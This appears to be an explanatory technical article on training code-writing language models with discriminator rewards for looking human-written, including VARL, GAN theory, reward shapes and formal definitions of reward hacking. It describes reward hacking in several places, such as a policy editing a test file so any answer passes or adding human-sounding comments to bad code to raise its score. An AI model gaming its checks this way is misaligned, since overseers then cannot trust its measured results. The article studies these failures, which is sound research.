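# Rewarding generated code for looking human-written: discriminator rewards and reward hacking

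## What a human-likeness reward for code is

A human-likeness reward for code is a training signal that encourages a language model to write programs that resemble the ones people write. A second neural network, trained to distinguish human-written code from model-written code, scores each new program, and the language model learns to maximise a reward that includes this score. Researchers borrowed the method from image generation and robotics, and few have yet tried it on code.

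The usual training signal for code is whether a program passes its unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Passing shows that the program works on those inputs, but not that a programmer would want to maintain it.

### Two repairs with the same test result

Take a short Python function that should return the mean of every run of `k` neighbouring values in a list:

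```python
def moving_average(values, k):
    out = []
    for i in range(len(values) - k):
        out.append(sum(values[i:i + k]) / k)
    return out
```

The loop stops one step early. `moving_average([1, 2, 3, 4], 2)` returns `[1.5, 2.5]` and loses the final 3.5. One repair changes a single line, to `for i in range(len(values) - k + 1):`. Another repair throws the loop away:

```python
def moving_average(values, k):
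    if not isinstance(k, int) or k < 1:
        raise ValueError("k must be a positive integer")
    data = [float(v) for v in values]
    if len(data) < k:
        return []
    total = sum(data[:k])
    averages = [total / k]
    for i in range(k, len(data)):
        total += data[i] - data[i - k]
        averages.append(total / k)
    return averages
```

Suppose the function comes with three tests: the call above, a list of one value, and a window longer than the list. Both repairs pass all three, so a training procedure that uses only test results can't distinguish between them.

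Better tests would help a little. The rewrite keeps a running total, so floating-point rounding loses the small numbers in the list `[1e16, 1, 1]`. With a window of one, it returns two zeros where the one-line repair returns two ones, and a test with that input would catch the difference. But most of what a reviewer would dislike doesn't affect the output. The rewrite adds lines to read, and the original mistake is no longer visible in the diff.

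Real models produce rewrites like this. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a function with a one-line boundary error that GPT-5.4 repaired by deleting five lines and inserting 60. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Extra code can also introduce bugs that the tests miss. In a case from *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a fix needed one check on the length of a message, and a language model added six. One of the six made the program read part of a timestamp as a status code whenever a message arrived incomplete. The tests still passed because none of them covered incomplete messages.

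METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this matters to software maintainers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. About half of the patches that passed the automated tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had actually merged). The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to feedback. Besides style, the maintainers objected that some patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and a reward for looking human would address those faults indirectly at best.

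Trainers can directly penalize an unwanted quality if a formula can measure it. One such formula is token edit distance, the number of tokens inserted or deleted to turn one program into another. The one-line repair above has a distance of two from the buggy version, and the rewrite has a far larger one. Zhu and colleagues used a similar measure, scaled by program length, and trained a four-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty on it. When the reward was for correctness alone, passing repairs exceeded the minimal edit by 0.189 on average. With the penalty, the excess fell to 0.050 and the pass rate rose slightly. This method needed no discriminator, but it did require knowing the minimal repair for every training example. The argument for using a discriminator therefore depends on qualities that nobody has managed to write as a formula.

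Rewarding human-like code is also different from rewarding minimal edits. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, collected 567 pairs of buggy and corrected programs from seven users of Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, and asked three OpenAI models to repair the buggy ones while changing as few lines as possible. The models tended to change more than the human had when the human correction was small, but often preserved more of the original when it was large. On problems with large human corrections, a reward for resembling people would favour bigger edits.

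### The vocabulary of the training

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023), the policy takes a prompt and the tokens written so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A reward is a number that the training procedure gives an output, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make outputs with high rewards more probable.

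Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are example outputs usually written by people, token by token. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model, called the policy, writes its own outputs, and an automatic correctness check, such as a compiler or a set of unit tests, determines the reward. The reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Shojaee and colleagues instead gave +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for a wrong answer, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that does not compile.

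Most papers in this literature update the policy with one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy, and usually uses a separate network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that network and compares each output's reward with the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt.

Trainers often add a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that discourages the policy from moving its token probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the policy's own starting point. The penalty is meant partly to keep the policy from forgetting what it learned earlier. It may also slow reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a policy can hack its verifier by editing the test file so that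 any answer passes, or hack its discriminator by adding a few human-sounding comments to bad code because such comments happen to raise the score.

### The training loop

The discriminator is a classifier that takes a program, usually together with the prompt, and estimates the probability that a person wrote the program. A discriminator reward is any reward computed from that estimate. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest published recipe for code. Its system, VARL, combines a discriminator with a verifier. One round of VARL runs as follows.

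1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, each of them a problem statement with a buggy program, and the policy writes several candidate repairs for each. Damani and colleagues used 128 prompts and eight candidates per prompt, so 1,024 programs a round.
2. The verifier runs the tests on every candidate, and the discriminator scores it. The reward is the product of the two results.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward. The update makes candidates above the average more probable and candidates below it less probable.
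4. The discriminator trains on human repairs with the label 1 and on the policy's fresh candidates with the label 0. Then the next round begins.

The last two steps can run in either order, since the trainer has already computed the rewards by then. Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator alone for 20 steps before the first full round, so that its early scores would carry some information.

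In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and a candidate $y$, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = v(x, y) \cdot D(\phi(y), x)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the candidate passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's score. This is a gated reward: a failing program earns nothing, however human it looks. The remaining symbol, $\phi$, is the feature map, a function that extracts the part of the output that the discriminator is allowed to see. In the bug-fixing experiment it only removed the policy's written reasoning and left the code. The discriminator's own objective is to make

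$$\log D(\phi(y_{\text{human}}), x) + \log\bigl(1 - D(\phi(y_{\text{policy}}), x)\bigr)$$

as large as possible on average. It reaches high values by scoring human repairs near 1 and the policy's repairs near 0.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the policy generates four passing candidates for the moving-average example, two one-line repairs and two rewrites. With the verifier alone, every candidate gets a reward of 1, which equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from this prompt. Now suppose the discriminator gives the repairs 0.7 and the rewrites 0.2. The average is 0.45, so the repairs are 0.25 above it and the rewrites 0.25 below. The next update shifts probability from rewrites towards one-line repairs, even though no one has defined either category.

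Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator only on policy outputs that passed the verifier. Otherwise, it could have improved its accuracy simply by detecting broken code, which the tests already catch. The filter makes it rely on other differences between the policy's code and human code.

Designs also differ in whether the discriminator trains alongside the policy and in what model it is built on. The discriminator in this loop is co-trained, meaning that it keeps learning from the policy's new outputs. A frozen discriminator keeps fixed weights while the policy trains. This takes less compute and is steadier, but the policy may drift towards programs unlike anything in the discriminator's training data, on which its scores mean little. VARL's discriminator is a copy of the language model with a classification layer on top. A smaller alternative is a code encoder, a pretrained network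 such as CodeBERT that turns code into a vector, called an embedding, which a light classifier then scores.

### Where the idea came from

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014. One network, the generator, produces artificial data such as images, and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real data. In the simplest version, which *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) sets out, the two networks play a zero-sum game. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied this scheme to behaviour. Earlier methods had first inferred an expert's goal and then trained a policy to achieve it, which could be slow. Their method, GAIL, trained the policy directly against a discriminator that compared its behaviour with the expert's. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that at the end point of this game,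 the discriminator outputs 0.5 in every case because it can no longer tell the two apart. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat GAIL as the model for the adversarial methods that followed. They also point out that imitation does not generally aim to surpass the expert. This is one reason to keep using a verifier when the demonstrations come from fallible programmers.

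An image generator can improve by following the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to raise the score. A text generator can't do this because tokens can't be changed slightly. For example, there is no token between `<` and `<=`. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score as its reward. Policy-gradient methods need only the score of each sampled text, not a gradient through the text itself. The discriminator could judge only complete sequences, so SeqGAN estimated the value of a partial text by completing it at random many times and averaging the discriminator's scores, as *Neural Text Generation* (2018) explains. The loop above omits that step. GRPO scores the finished program once and applies the same correction to all of its tokens.

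### Rewards that look similar

A similarity reward compares the policy's program with one reference solution. Shojaee and colleagues counted how many pieces of the reference's syntax tree (the nested structure of its statements and expressions) reappeared in the output, and added a similar count for the flow of data between variables. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) combines overlap in tokens with overlap in syntax trees. Such a reward penalises a good answer that differs from the reference. For example, a repair to the moving average that loops over the end of each window instead of its start would lose points, although it is correct and a person might well have written it. A discriminator scores a candidate without seeing the reference, using what it learned from thousands of repairs of other programs. It is somewhat less reliable, however. *Reward Engineering for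 Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, notes that learned evaluators may drift as models change, whereas a fixed overlap formula does not depend on any model.

With a language model as judge, trainers write instructions ("prefer the more readable patch") and a general-purpose model returns a score or picks a winner. Someone has to put the standard into words first, whereas a discriminator learns one from demonstrations. Damani and colleagues object that judges and related methods reduce quality to a single number, which seems a weak objection because a discriminator also outputs a single number. Their better point is that a co-trained discriminator changes along with the policy. A trick that earns high scores from a fixed judge will keep earning them, but a co-trained discriminator receives the same trick in its next batch with the label 0.

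The discriminator is most similar to a preference model, which is also a trained network that maps a program to a score. A preference model learns to predict which outputs people will judge better, so its labels are opinions about quality. The discriminator's labels record only who wrote the code, so any collection of human repairs supplies them without annotators. As a result, a careless human patch is labeled 1 while an excellent patch from the policy is labeled 0. Whether a higher score means better code therefore depends on whose code the trainers collected.

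## What the reward asks for in theory

In theory, a discriminator's score for a program depends on how often people write that program relative to how often the policy writes it. The same program's score can therefore fall just because the policy has started writing it more often.

### The best possible discriminator

Fix one prompt, and let $z$ stand for whatever the feature map leaves visible, which could be a whole program or only the size of an edit. Let $\rho(z)$ be the probability that a human answer has features $z$, and $\pi(z)$ the probability that the policy's answer does. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out which discriminator reaches the highest possible value of the training objective. The objective is a sum with one term for each $z$:

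$$\rho(z) \log D(z) + \pi(z) \log\bigl(1 - D(z)\bigr)$$

If $D$ can be any function at all, each term has its own best value of $D(z)$. The derivative of the term is $\rho/D - \pi/(1-D)$, which is zero when

$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}.$$

This is the probability that a person wrote an answer with features $z$, if half of all answers come from people and half from the policy. Damani and colleagues balance their discriminator's batches this way. With three policy answers for every human answer, the formula would be $\rho/(\rho + 3\pi)$.

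Suppose that fixes for some bug come in three styles, and that the feature map shows only the style.

| | Small edit | Medium edit | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, $\rho$ | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Policy, $\pi$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Score, $D^*$ | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

If the reward is the score itself, the policy's average reward is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.43 + 0.6 × 0.08, or about 0.29. GRPO subtracts this average, which leaves small edits at +0.51, medium edits at +0.14 and rewrites at −0.21. Medium edits score above the average, so the update makes them more common, even though the policy already makes them more often than people do. If the discriminator keeps training, later rounds can correct this.

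The optimal discriminator's score, $D^* = r/(1+r)$, depends only on $r = \rho/\pi$, the ratio of how often humans write a fix to how often the policy does. A style that makes up 1% of human fixes and 0.1% of the policy's would score 0.91, higher than the small edit most people choose.

### Four ways to turn the score into a reward

The trainer can use $D$ directly or pass it through a function $g$ first. Damani and colleagues analysed four choices, each of which rewards closeness between the two distributions by a different measure. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert Q) = \sum P \log (P/Q)$, measures how far $P$ is from $Q$ and is zero only when they are equal. In the table, $m$ is the average of $\rho$ and $\pi$, the squared Hellinger distance $H^2$ is $1 - \sum \sqrt{\rho\pi}$, and the Vincze–Le Cam divergence $\Delta$ is $\sum (\rho - \pi)^2/(\rho + \pi)$.

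| Reward $g(D)$ | With $D = D^*$ | Range | Policy's mean reward | Mean in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, $\log \frac{D}{1-D}$ | $\log r$ | unbounded both ways | $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \rho)$, the reverse KL | −1.27 |
| Softplus, $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+r)$ | above 0, no upper limit | $\log 2 - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert m)$ | 0.48 |
| Square root, $\sqrt{\frac{D}{1-D}}$ | $\sqrt{r}$ | above 0, no upper limit | $1 - H^2$ | 0.75 |
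| $D$ itself | $\frac{r}{1+r}$ | 0 to 1 | $\frac12 - \frac14\Delta$ | 0.29 |

The last row comes from writing the mean reward as $\sum \rho\pi/(\rho+\pi)$ and using the identity

$$\frac{\rho\pi}{\rho+\pi} = \frac{\rho+\pi}{4} - \frac{(\rho-\pi)^2}{4(\rho+\pi)}.$$

The first term on the right sums to one half. All four mean rewards are highest when $\pi = \rho$, but they behave differently before $\pi$ reaches $\rho$. Two properties matter especially when a verifier gates the reward.

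One requirement is that the reward should never be negative. Under the gate, a failing program earns 0. With the logit, a passing rewrite in the example earns −2.48 and a passing medium edit earns −0.29, so the policy earns more by breaking the program than by fixing it in either style. If half of its outputs passed regardless of style, its expected reward would be −0.64, and raising the pass rate to 100% would lower it to −1.27. Something similar seems to happen in games. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) found that the logit reward did badly on a set of simple video games. They think its mostly negative rewards taught agents to end episodes early.

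The other property is an upper limit. Suppose people write some style in 1% of fixes and the policy writes it once in a million outputs, so that $r$ is 10,000. The square-root reward for one such output is 100, compared with 2 for a small edit. In a group with one of these outputs and seven small edits, the average reward is 14.25, so the update makes the small edits less likely. With $D$ as the reward, the rare output gets 0.9999 and each small edit gets 0.80. Damani and colleagues chose $D$ because it was the only one of the four with both properties.

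The drawback of the limit is that $D$ is nearly flat at its ends. An output that scores 0.001 is ten times more human-like, by the ratio, than one that scores 0.0001, but the difference in reward is too small to teach the policy much. The logit would separate them by 2.3. Chirra and colleagues give some evidence that the exact shape matters. They had a language model propose reward functions and kept the ones whose trained agents came closest to the expert's behaviour. The winning function also stays between 0 and 1, but it drops off much faster. When the logarithm of $r$ is −1.8, which they associate with almost random behaviour, $D$ still gives 0.14 and the winning function gives 0.004. In a comparison of three bounded S-shaped rewards on one game, $D$ came last. That experiment had no verifier and involved no code, and the winning function doesn't correspond to any known divergence. But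 the result suggests that having both of Damani's properties isn't enough to make $D$ the best choice.

### What each policy update follows

The table gives mean rewards for a discriminator that adjusts whenever the policy changes. In a policy update, however, the trainer computes the scores, treats them as constants and then changes the policy.

With $D$ held constant, the mean reward is $\sum \pi(z) D(z)$, and its derivative with respect to $\pi(z)$ is $D(z)$. If $D$ adjusted at once, the mean reward would be $\sum \rho\pi/(\rho+\pi)$, and its derivative would be $\rho^2/(\rho+\pi)^2$, which is $D(z)^2$. In the example, the derivatives are 0.80, 0.43 and 0.08 if $D$ is constant, and 0.64, 0.18 and 0.006 if it adjusts. The second set is smaller because producing more of a style lowers that style's score, an effect that an actual update ignores.

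Both versions have a stationary point at $\pi = \rho$. At that point $D$ is one half for every style, so the first gradient is one half for every style and the second is one quarter. Probabilities must sum to one, so the policy can make one style more likely only by making others less likely. Because the gradients are equal across styles, such a shift doesn't change the objective to first order.

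The actual updates therefore do not descend the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the divergence that a generator descends when the discriminator is held fixed. For the reward $D$, this divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \Vert m)$, which depends on the policy only through $-\sum \rho \log(\rho + \pi)$, whose derivative with respect to $\pi$ is $-D$. For the softplus reward, the divergence changes from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert m)$ to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert m)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \Vert m)$. The logit and square-root rewards keep the divergences in the table. None of this changes the target, and Shannon and colleagues point out that all these divergences behave alike, up to scale, once the two distributions are close.

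The choice of reward matters more when the generator is far from the target. Goodfellow's group recommended another reward, $\log D$, because it gives stronger gradients early in training, and many people treated it as a practical trick. Shannon and colleagues showed that it makes the generator minimise a different divergence that tolerates a loss of variety. Since $\log D$ is always negative, it would also fail under a verifier's gate.

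The reward $D$ also penalizes a lack of variety only slightly. A policy that made 85% small edits, 15% medium edits and no rewrites would receive 0.487 from a fully retrained discriminator, compared with 0.5 for a perfect match. If humans rewrite 5% of the time because patching can't fix some programs, a policy gains very little reward by learning to rewrite them.

### Exploiting a frozen discriminator

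If the discriminator from the example is frozen while the policy keeps training, the scores stay at 0.80, 0.43 and 0.08. The mean reward is a weighted average of these scores, so the best policy makes only small edits, which score highest, and earns 0.80. A policy that behaved exactly like people would earn 0.71.

When the policy mostly wrote rewrites, the discriminator correctly scored a small edit as 80% likely to be human. But training the policy to maximize that score makes it exaggerate how often human programmers make small edits. Another choice of $g$ would not help, because all four functions in the table increase with $D$ and so have their maximum at the same style.

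A KL penalty can help, and in one special case it solves the problem completely. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy, on whose outputs the trainer fitted the frozen discriminator. Take the logit as the reward, without a gate, and add a KL penalty towards $\pi_0$ with a weight of exactly one. The objective is then

$$\sum \pi \log\frac{\rho}{\pi_0} - \sum \pi \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \rho),$$

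and its maximum is the human distribution. The result is fragile, though. With half that weight, the best policy makes 96% small edits. It also requires accurate scores for everything the policy might come to write.

### Chasing a co-trained discriminator

Retraining the discriminator removes the reward for the caricature. Once the policy makes only small edits, the optimal discriminator gives them 0.80/1.80, or 0.44. Medium edits and rewrites now come only from people, so they score 1, and the policy's best response is never to make a small edit. If it switched to rewrites alone, the next discriminator would give rewrites 0.05 and everything else 1, and the best response would change again. A policy that matches the human distribution exactly earns 0.5 against its own discriminator, but one that jumps to the best response each time never converges to that match.

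Real policies move in much smaller steps. The convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues requires small steps and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before each one. They warned that a generator trained for too long between discriminator updates can collapse onto a few outputs. A language model may recover from this slowly, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy samples. A style with a probability of 1% appears in about one in every thirteen groups of eight candidates, and a style with a probability of exactly zero would never come back.

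An out-of-date discriminator also gives a misleading measure of progress. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) describes how researchers came to interpret adversarial training as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, estimated from samples using the discriminator's objective. In the example, the estimate starts at the correct value of 0.24. When the policy jumps to small edits only, the old discriminator's estimate falls to −0.33, which is impossible because a divergence can't be negative. The true value is 0.07. *GANs beyond divergence minimization* (2018) reports that this happens in practice, where the estimate alternates between sensible values after the discriminator trains and impossible ones after the generator trains.

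Damani and colleagues try to damp the swings with replay buffers. Half of the policy outputs in each discriminator batch are recent, and the other half are a random sample of all passing outputs so far. Suppose the old half still has the original mix of styles and the recent half is all small edits. The policy outputs in the batch are then 60% small edits, 10% medium edits and 30% rewrites, which score 0.57, 0.60 and 0.14. Rewrites stay unattractive, and the incentive to abandon small edits nearly disappears. However, the buffer temporarily shifts the target, because the discriminator compares human-written code with a mix of the policy's past and present outputs. The present policy therefore gains by overcompensating for its past until the old samples become a negligible share of the buffer. Damani and colleagues say that their measures reduced training instability but did not eliminate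 it.

### Pass rate times resemblance

For the gated reward, Damani and colleagues state that the expected reward on a prompt splits into two factors,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[v \cdot g(D)\bigr] = \alpha A.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the policy's outputs that pass the verifier. The affinity $A$ measures how closely the policy resembles people. It is the average of $g(D(z))$ over all $z$, weighted by $\pi(z)$. Damani and colleagues define $\pi(z)$ over all of the policy's outputs, but the equation generally fails under that definition because some styles pass more often than others.

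Suppose every rewrite in the example passes, but only half of the small and medium edits do. The pass rate is 0.8, and the passing outputs are 12.5% small edits, 12.5% medium edits and 75% rewrites. The discriminator trains only on passing outputs, so its scores for the three styles are 0.86, 0.55 and 0.06. The true expected reward is 0.1 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.06, which is about 0.18. The formula gives 0.26 because it weights the scores by the style mix of all outputs, including failures.

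Defining $\pi$ inside the affinity as the distribution of passing outputs fixes the error. The affinity is then 0.22, and 0.8 × 0.22 gives the correct 0.18. This definition also matches how the discriminator is trained, so the results in the table still hold with passing outputs in place of all outputs.

But the two factors are no longer independent. If rewrites had also passed only half the time, the pass rate would have been 0.5, the affinity 0.29, and their product 0.15. Making every rewrite pass raises the pass rate by 60% but the objective by only about 22%, because the passing outputs now look less human.

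Even with the gate, the policy can learn to prefer a style that passes less often. Damani and colleagues describe the gate as making correctness the primary objective, and it does deny any reward to human-looking code that fails, which would still earn something if the trainer added the two rewards instead. In the example, though, small edits earn 0.43 on average, counting the half that fail, while rewrites always pass but earn 0.06. The update therefore favours small edits, and unless the policy gets better at them, the pass rate drops from 0.8 towards 0.5.

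### When the assumptions fail

The derivations above assume a discriminator that can represent any function and has seen enough of both distributions to estimate them. This is much harder to achieve for whole programs than for three styles, and Damani and colleagues had one human fix per prompt. A discriminator with unlimited capacity could memorise those fixes and score everything else 0, so the method depends on the network generalising from one bug to another. The formula for $D^*$ doesn't predict how well it will generalise. Shannon and colleagues add that a discriminator with a restricted form can leave training stuck at a point other than the intended one.

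A discriminator that is too accurate can also leave the policy without a useful signal. If no policy output could pass for a human one, the optimal discriminator gives 1 to every human program and 0 to every policy program, a case that *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) identifies as a practical difficulty. A trivial difference is enough, such as a blank line that the policy always leaves at the end of a file. Every candidate then earns 0, as does the group average, and the policy learns nothing about the size of its edits. To avoid this, Damani and colleagues update the discriminator only while its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%. This gives up some accuracy to keep a usable signal, although in theory the best-trained discriminator gives the best gradient.

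A feature map can hide blank lines from the discriminator, but then the reward can't depend on anything the map hides. If the map keeps only the size of an edit, the policy can match the human distribution of edit sizes perfectly while writing code that nobody can read.

The most serious gap concerns programs that neither people nor the policy had written when the discriminator was trained. For such a program, $\rho$ and $\pi$ are both zero, so its term in the training objective is zero whatever its score. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the optimal discriminator does not need to be defined for these programs, but a real network still gives them a score. If it happens to give 0.95 to small edits with a certain odd comment attached, a policy that finds this combination gets a higher reward than the 0.80 available for ordinary small edits. The reward stays high if the discriminator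 is frozen, whereas retraining would push the score towards 0.

### A formal definition of a hackable reward

So far the standard of success has been resemblance, but what trainers usually want is good code. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that covers any reward used as a stand-in for another. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected true reward and $J_2$ its expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

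$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every style correctly. Suppose a reviewer values a small edit at 1, a medium edit at 0.9 and a rewrite at 0. The proxy is the frozen discriminator, which ranks them in the same order but scores them 0.80, 0.43 and 0.08. One policy makes only medium edits, and another makes 60% small edits and 40% rewrites. The reviewer prefers the first, by an average of 0.9 to 0.6. The discriminator gives the second a higher average score, 0.51 to 0.43, because it rates medium edits too low relative to the other two.

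Skalse and colleagues proved that hackable proxy rewards are almost unavoidable. If a policy may choose any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so two non-constant rewards that disagree on any trade-off will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Among a finite set of policies, there are unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They therefore recommend limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. They also mention imitation learning as a possible alternative to optimising rewards, but using a discriminator reward doesn't avoid the problem, because it imitates by optimising a reward.

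The definition is strict, as its authors admit, and a proxy that counts as hackable may never cause harm. In the reviewer example, the policy that maximises the proxy makes only small edits, which the reviewer also likes best. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what worries practitioners. It calls a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. By this definition, the frozen discriminator is not hackable with the reviewer above. It would be hackable with a reviewer who accepts only medium edits, say because small ones leave part of the bug in place and rewrites take too long to read. The discriminator's scores still correlate weakly with that reviewer's judgements under the starting policy, at about 0.24, but optimising for them reduces the share of edits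 the reviewer accepts from 20% to zero.

Both definitions treat the proxy as a fixed function, so they apply to a co-trained discriminator only at a single point in training. They also don't fit the goal of resembling human code, because a fixed score for each program can't make a policy reproduce a distribution without something else, such as a KL penalty. For the human mix of 80%, 15% and 5% to be the best policy under a fixed reward, all three styles would have to receive the same reward, and then every other mix of them would be just as good.

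## How a code encoder turns a program into a score

In a discriminator built on a code encoder, a tokenizer splits the program into tokens, the encoder compresses the tokens into one vector, and a small classifier network turns the vector into a score. In the theory above, the score could depend on anything the feature map leaves visible, but in practice it can depend only on the information kept in the vector. The encoder therefore acts as a second feature map, which its makers designed for other purposes.

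### From code to a number

The tokenizer splits the task description and the one-line repair of `moving_average` into words, symbols and fragments of words, so the function's name might become `moving`, `_` and `average`. CodeBERT, the encoder in the example, takes as input a start marker, then the description, a separator, the program and an end marker.

Each token starts as a vector that depends only on the token and its position. CodeBERT passes these vectors through 12 layers. Each layer replaces every vector with a new one, computed from a weighted mix of all the vectors in the sequence. The vector for the `k` in `range(len(values) - k + 1)` therefore starts out much like the vector for any other `k` and ends up reflecting that token's place in the loop. The marker at the front doesn't represent any text, so its final vector can summarize the whole input. *The EarlyBIRD Catches the Bug*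 (2023) describes this as the usual choice for classifying code, though some researchers average the vectors of all the tokens instead.

CodeBERT's summary vector has 768 numbers. If it had only three, say (0.9, −0.4, 0.5), a classifier with weights (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and a constant of 0.14 would compute 0.54 − 0.08 − 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.40. A real classifier often has one or two extra layers, but it also outputs a single raw number. The logistic function would turn 0.40 into a probability of 0.60 that a person wrote the program.

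### What CodeBERT learned

In *CodeBERT*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained the 125-million-parameter encoder on functions from public GitHub repositories in six languages: Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. About 2.1 million functions had documentation and 6.4 million did not. The dataset excluded functions shorter than three lines, functions with "test" in their names, and projects that no other project used. CodeBERT therefore learned mostly from library-like code, while Damani's bug fixes come from programming contests.

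Feng and colleagues trained CodeBERT on two objectives. In the first, they hid 15% of the tokens and CodeBERT had to predict them. In the second, simple statistical models replaced some tokens with plausible alternatives, and CodeBERT had to decide for every token whether it was the original. The second objective resembles adversarial training, but it labels exact matches differently. CodeBERT's training counts a replacement as real if it happens to equal the original token, whereas a discriminator for human-likeness gets the label 0 for every policy output, including a repair identical to the human one.

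Feng and colleagues hid a `max` or a `min` in 2,615 functions and left the documentation visible. A version of CodeBERT trained only on the first objective chose correctly in 86% of cases, and RoBERTa, a text model with the same architecture, did so in 62%. When CodeBERT received only the code before the gap, its accuracy fell to 59%. Much of the encoder's advantage thus comes from using context on both sides of a token, which the discriminator can do because it scores finished programs.

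Later encoders changed the training objectives, but none of the objectives below concerns who wrote the code. GraphCodeBERT also learned to predict data flow, or which variable a value comes from. CodeT5 learned to find identifiers and restore hidden variable names. *Enhancing LLM-based Fault Localization with a Functionality-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework* (2025) describes UniXcoder as adding further views of the code, and CodeT5+ as combining code understanding and generation in one framework.

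Newer embedding models mostly start from large language models, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) explains. One example is Nomic Embed Code, which has seven billion parameters. *CORE-Bench* (2026) compares several others, including Jina's code embeddings, which start from Qwen2.5-Coder, and CodeRankEmbed, which has only 137 million parameters. The larger models are slow to run on a thousand programs a round. In *Recall Before Rerank* (2026), Code Llama, which produced vectors of 4,096 numbers, ran at about one eightieth of the speed of SPT-Code, an older encoder with vectors of 768. A larger model also isn't always better. In *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), Jina's 1.5-billion-parameter model was slightly worse than its 0.5-billion version at finding code that matches other code (0.671 against 0.677 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1).

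Developers train these encoders for search, often by pulling the vectors of matching items together. A search engine should find a correct function whether it is written neatly or badly, so a good search embedding may discard some of the style information that a human-likeness reward needs.

### Scoring programs in pairs

Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, used CodeBERT in a discriminator that compares two programs. Their method, RLCF, gives the policy −1 if its Java program doesn't compile. If it does compile, the reward is the discriminator's comparison of the program with a reference solution. For a prompt $x$ and programs $y_0$ and $y_1$, the comparison is

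$$D(x, y_0, y_1) = \tanh\bigl(s(x, y_0) - s(x, y_1)\bigr), \qquad s(x, y) = \mathrm{MLP}\bigl(\mathrm{CodeBERT}(x \circ y)\bigr).$$

Here $x \circ y$ is the prompt joined to the program, and MLP is the small classifier network. The function $\tanh$ maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so this $D$ is not a probability.

Suppose the network outputs 0.4 for the generated program and 1.2 for the reference. The difference is −0.8, so the policy's reward is $\tanh(-0.8)$, or about −0.66. If the two scores were swapped, the reward would be about +0.66, and if the programs were identical, it would be 0.

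Both programs go through the same CodeBERT and classifier, with the same weights. The training objective always puts the generated program first and minimizes $D$. If each position had its own network, the first could learn to subtract 10 from every score, and the discriminator would look almost perfect without using the programs. With shared weights, any such constant applies to both scores and cancels. Swapping the programs only flips the sign of the difference between their scores, whatever the weights are, so the discriminator can't learn to favor a program because of its position.

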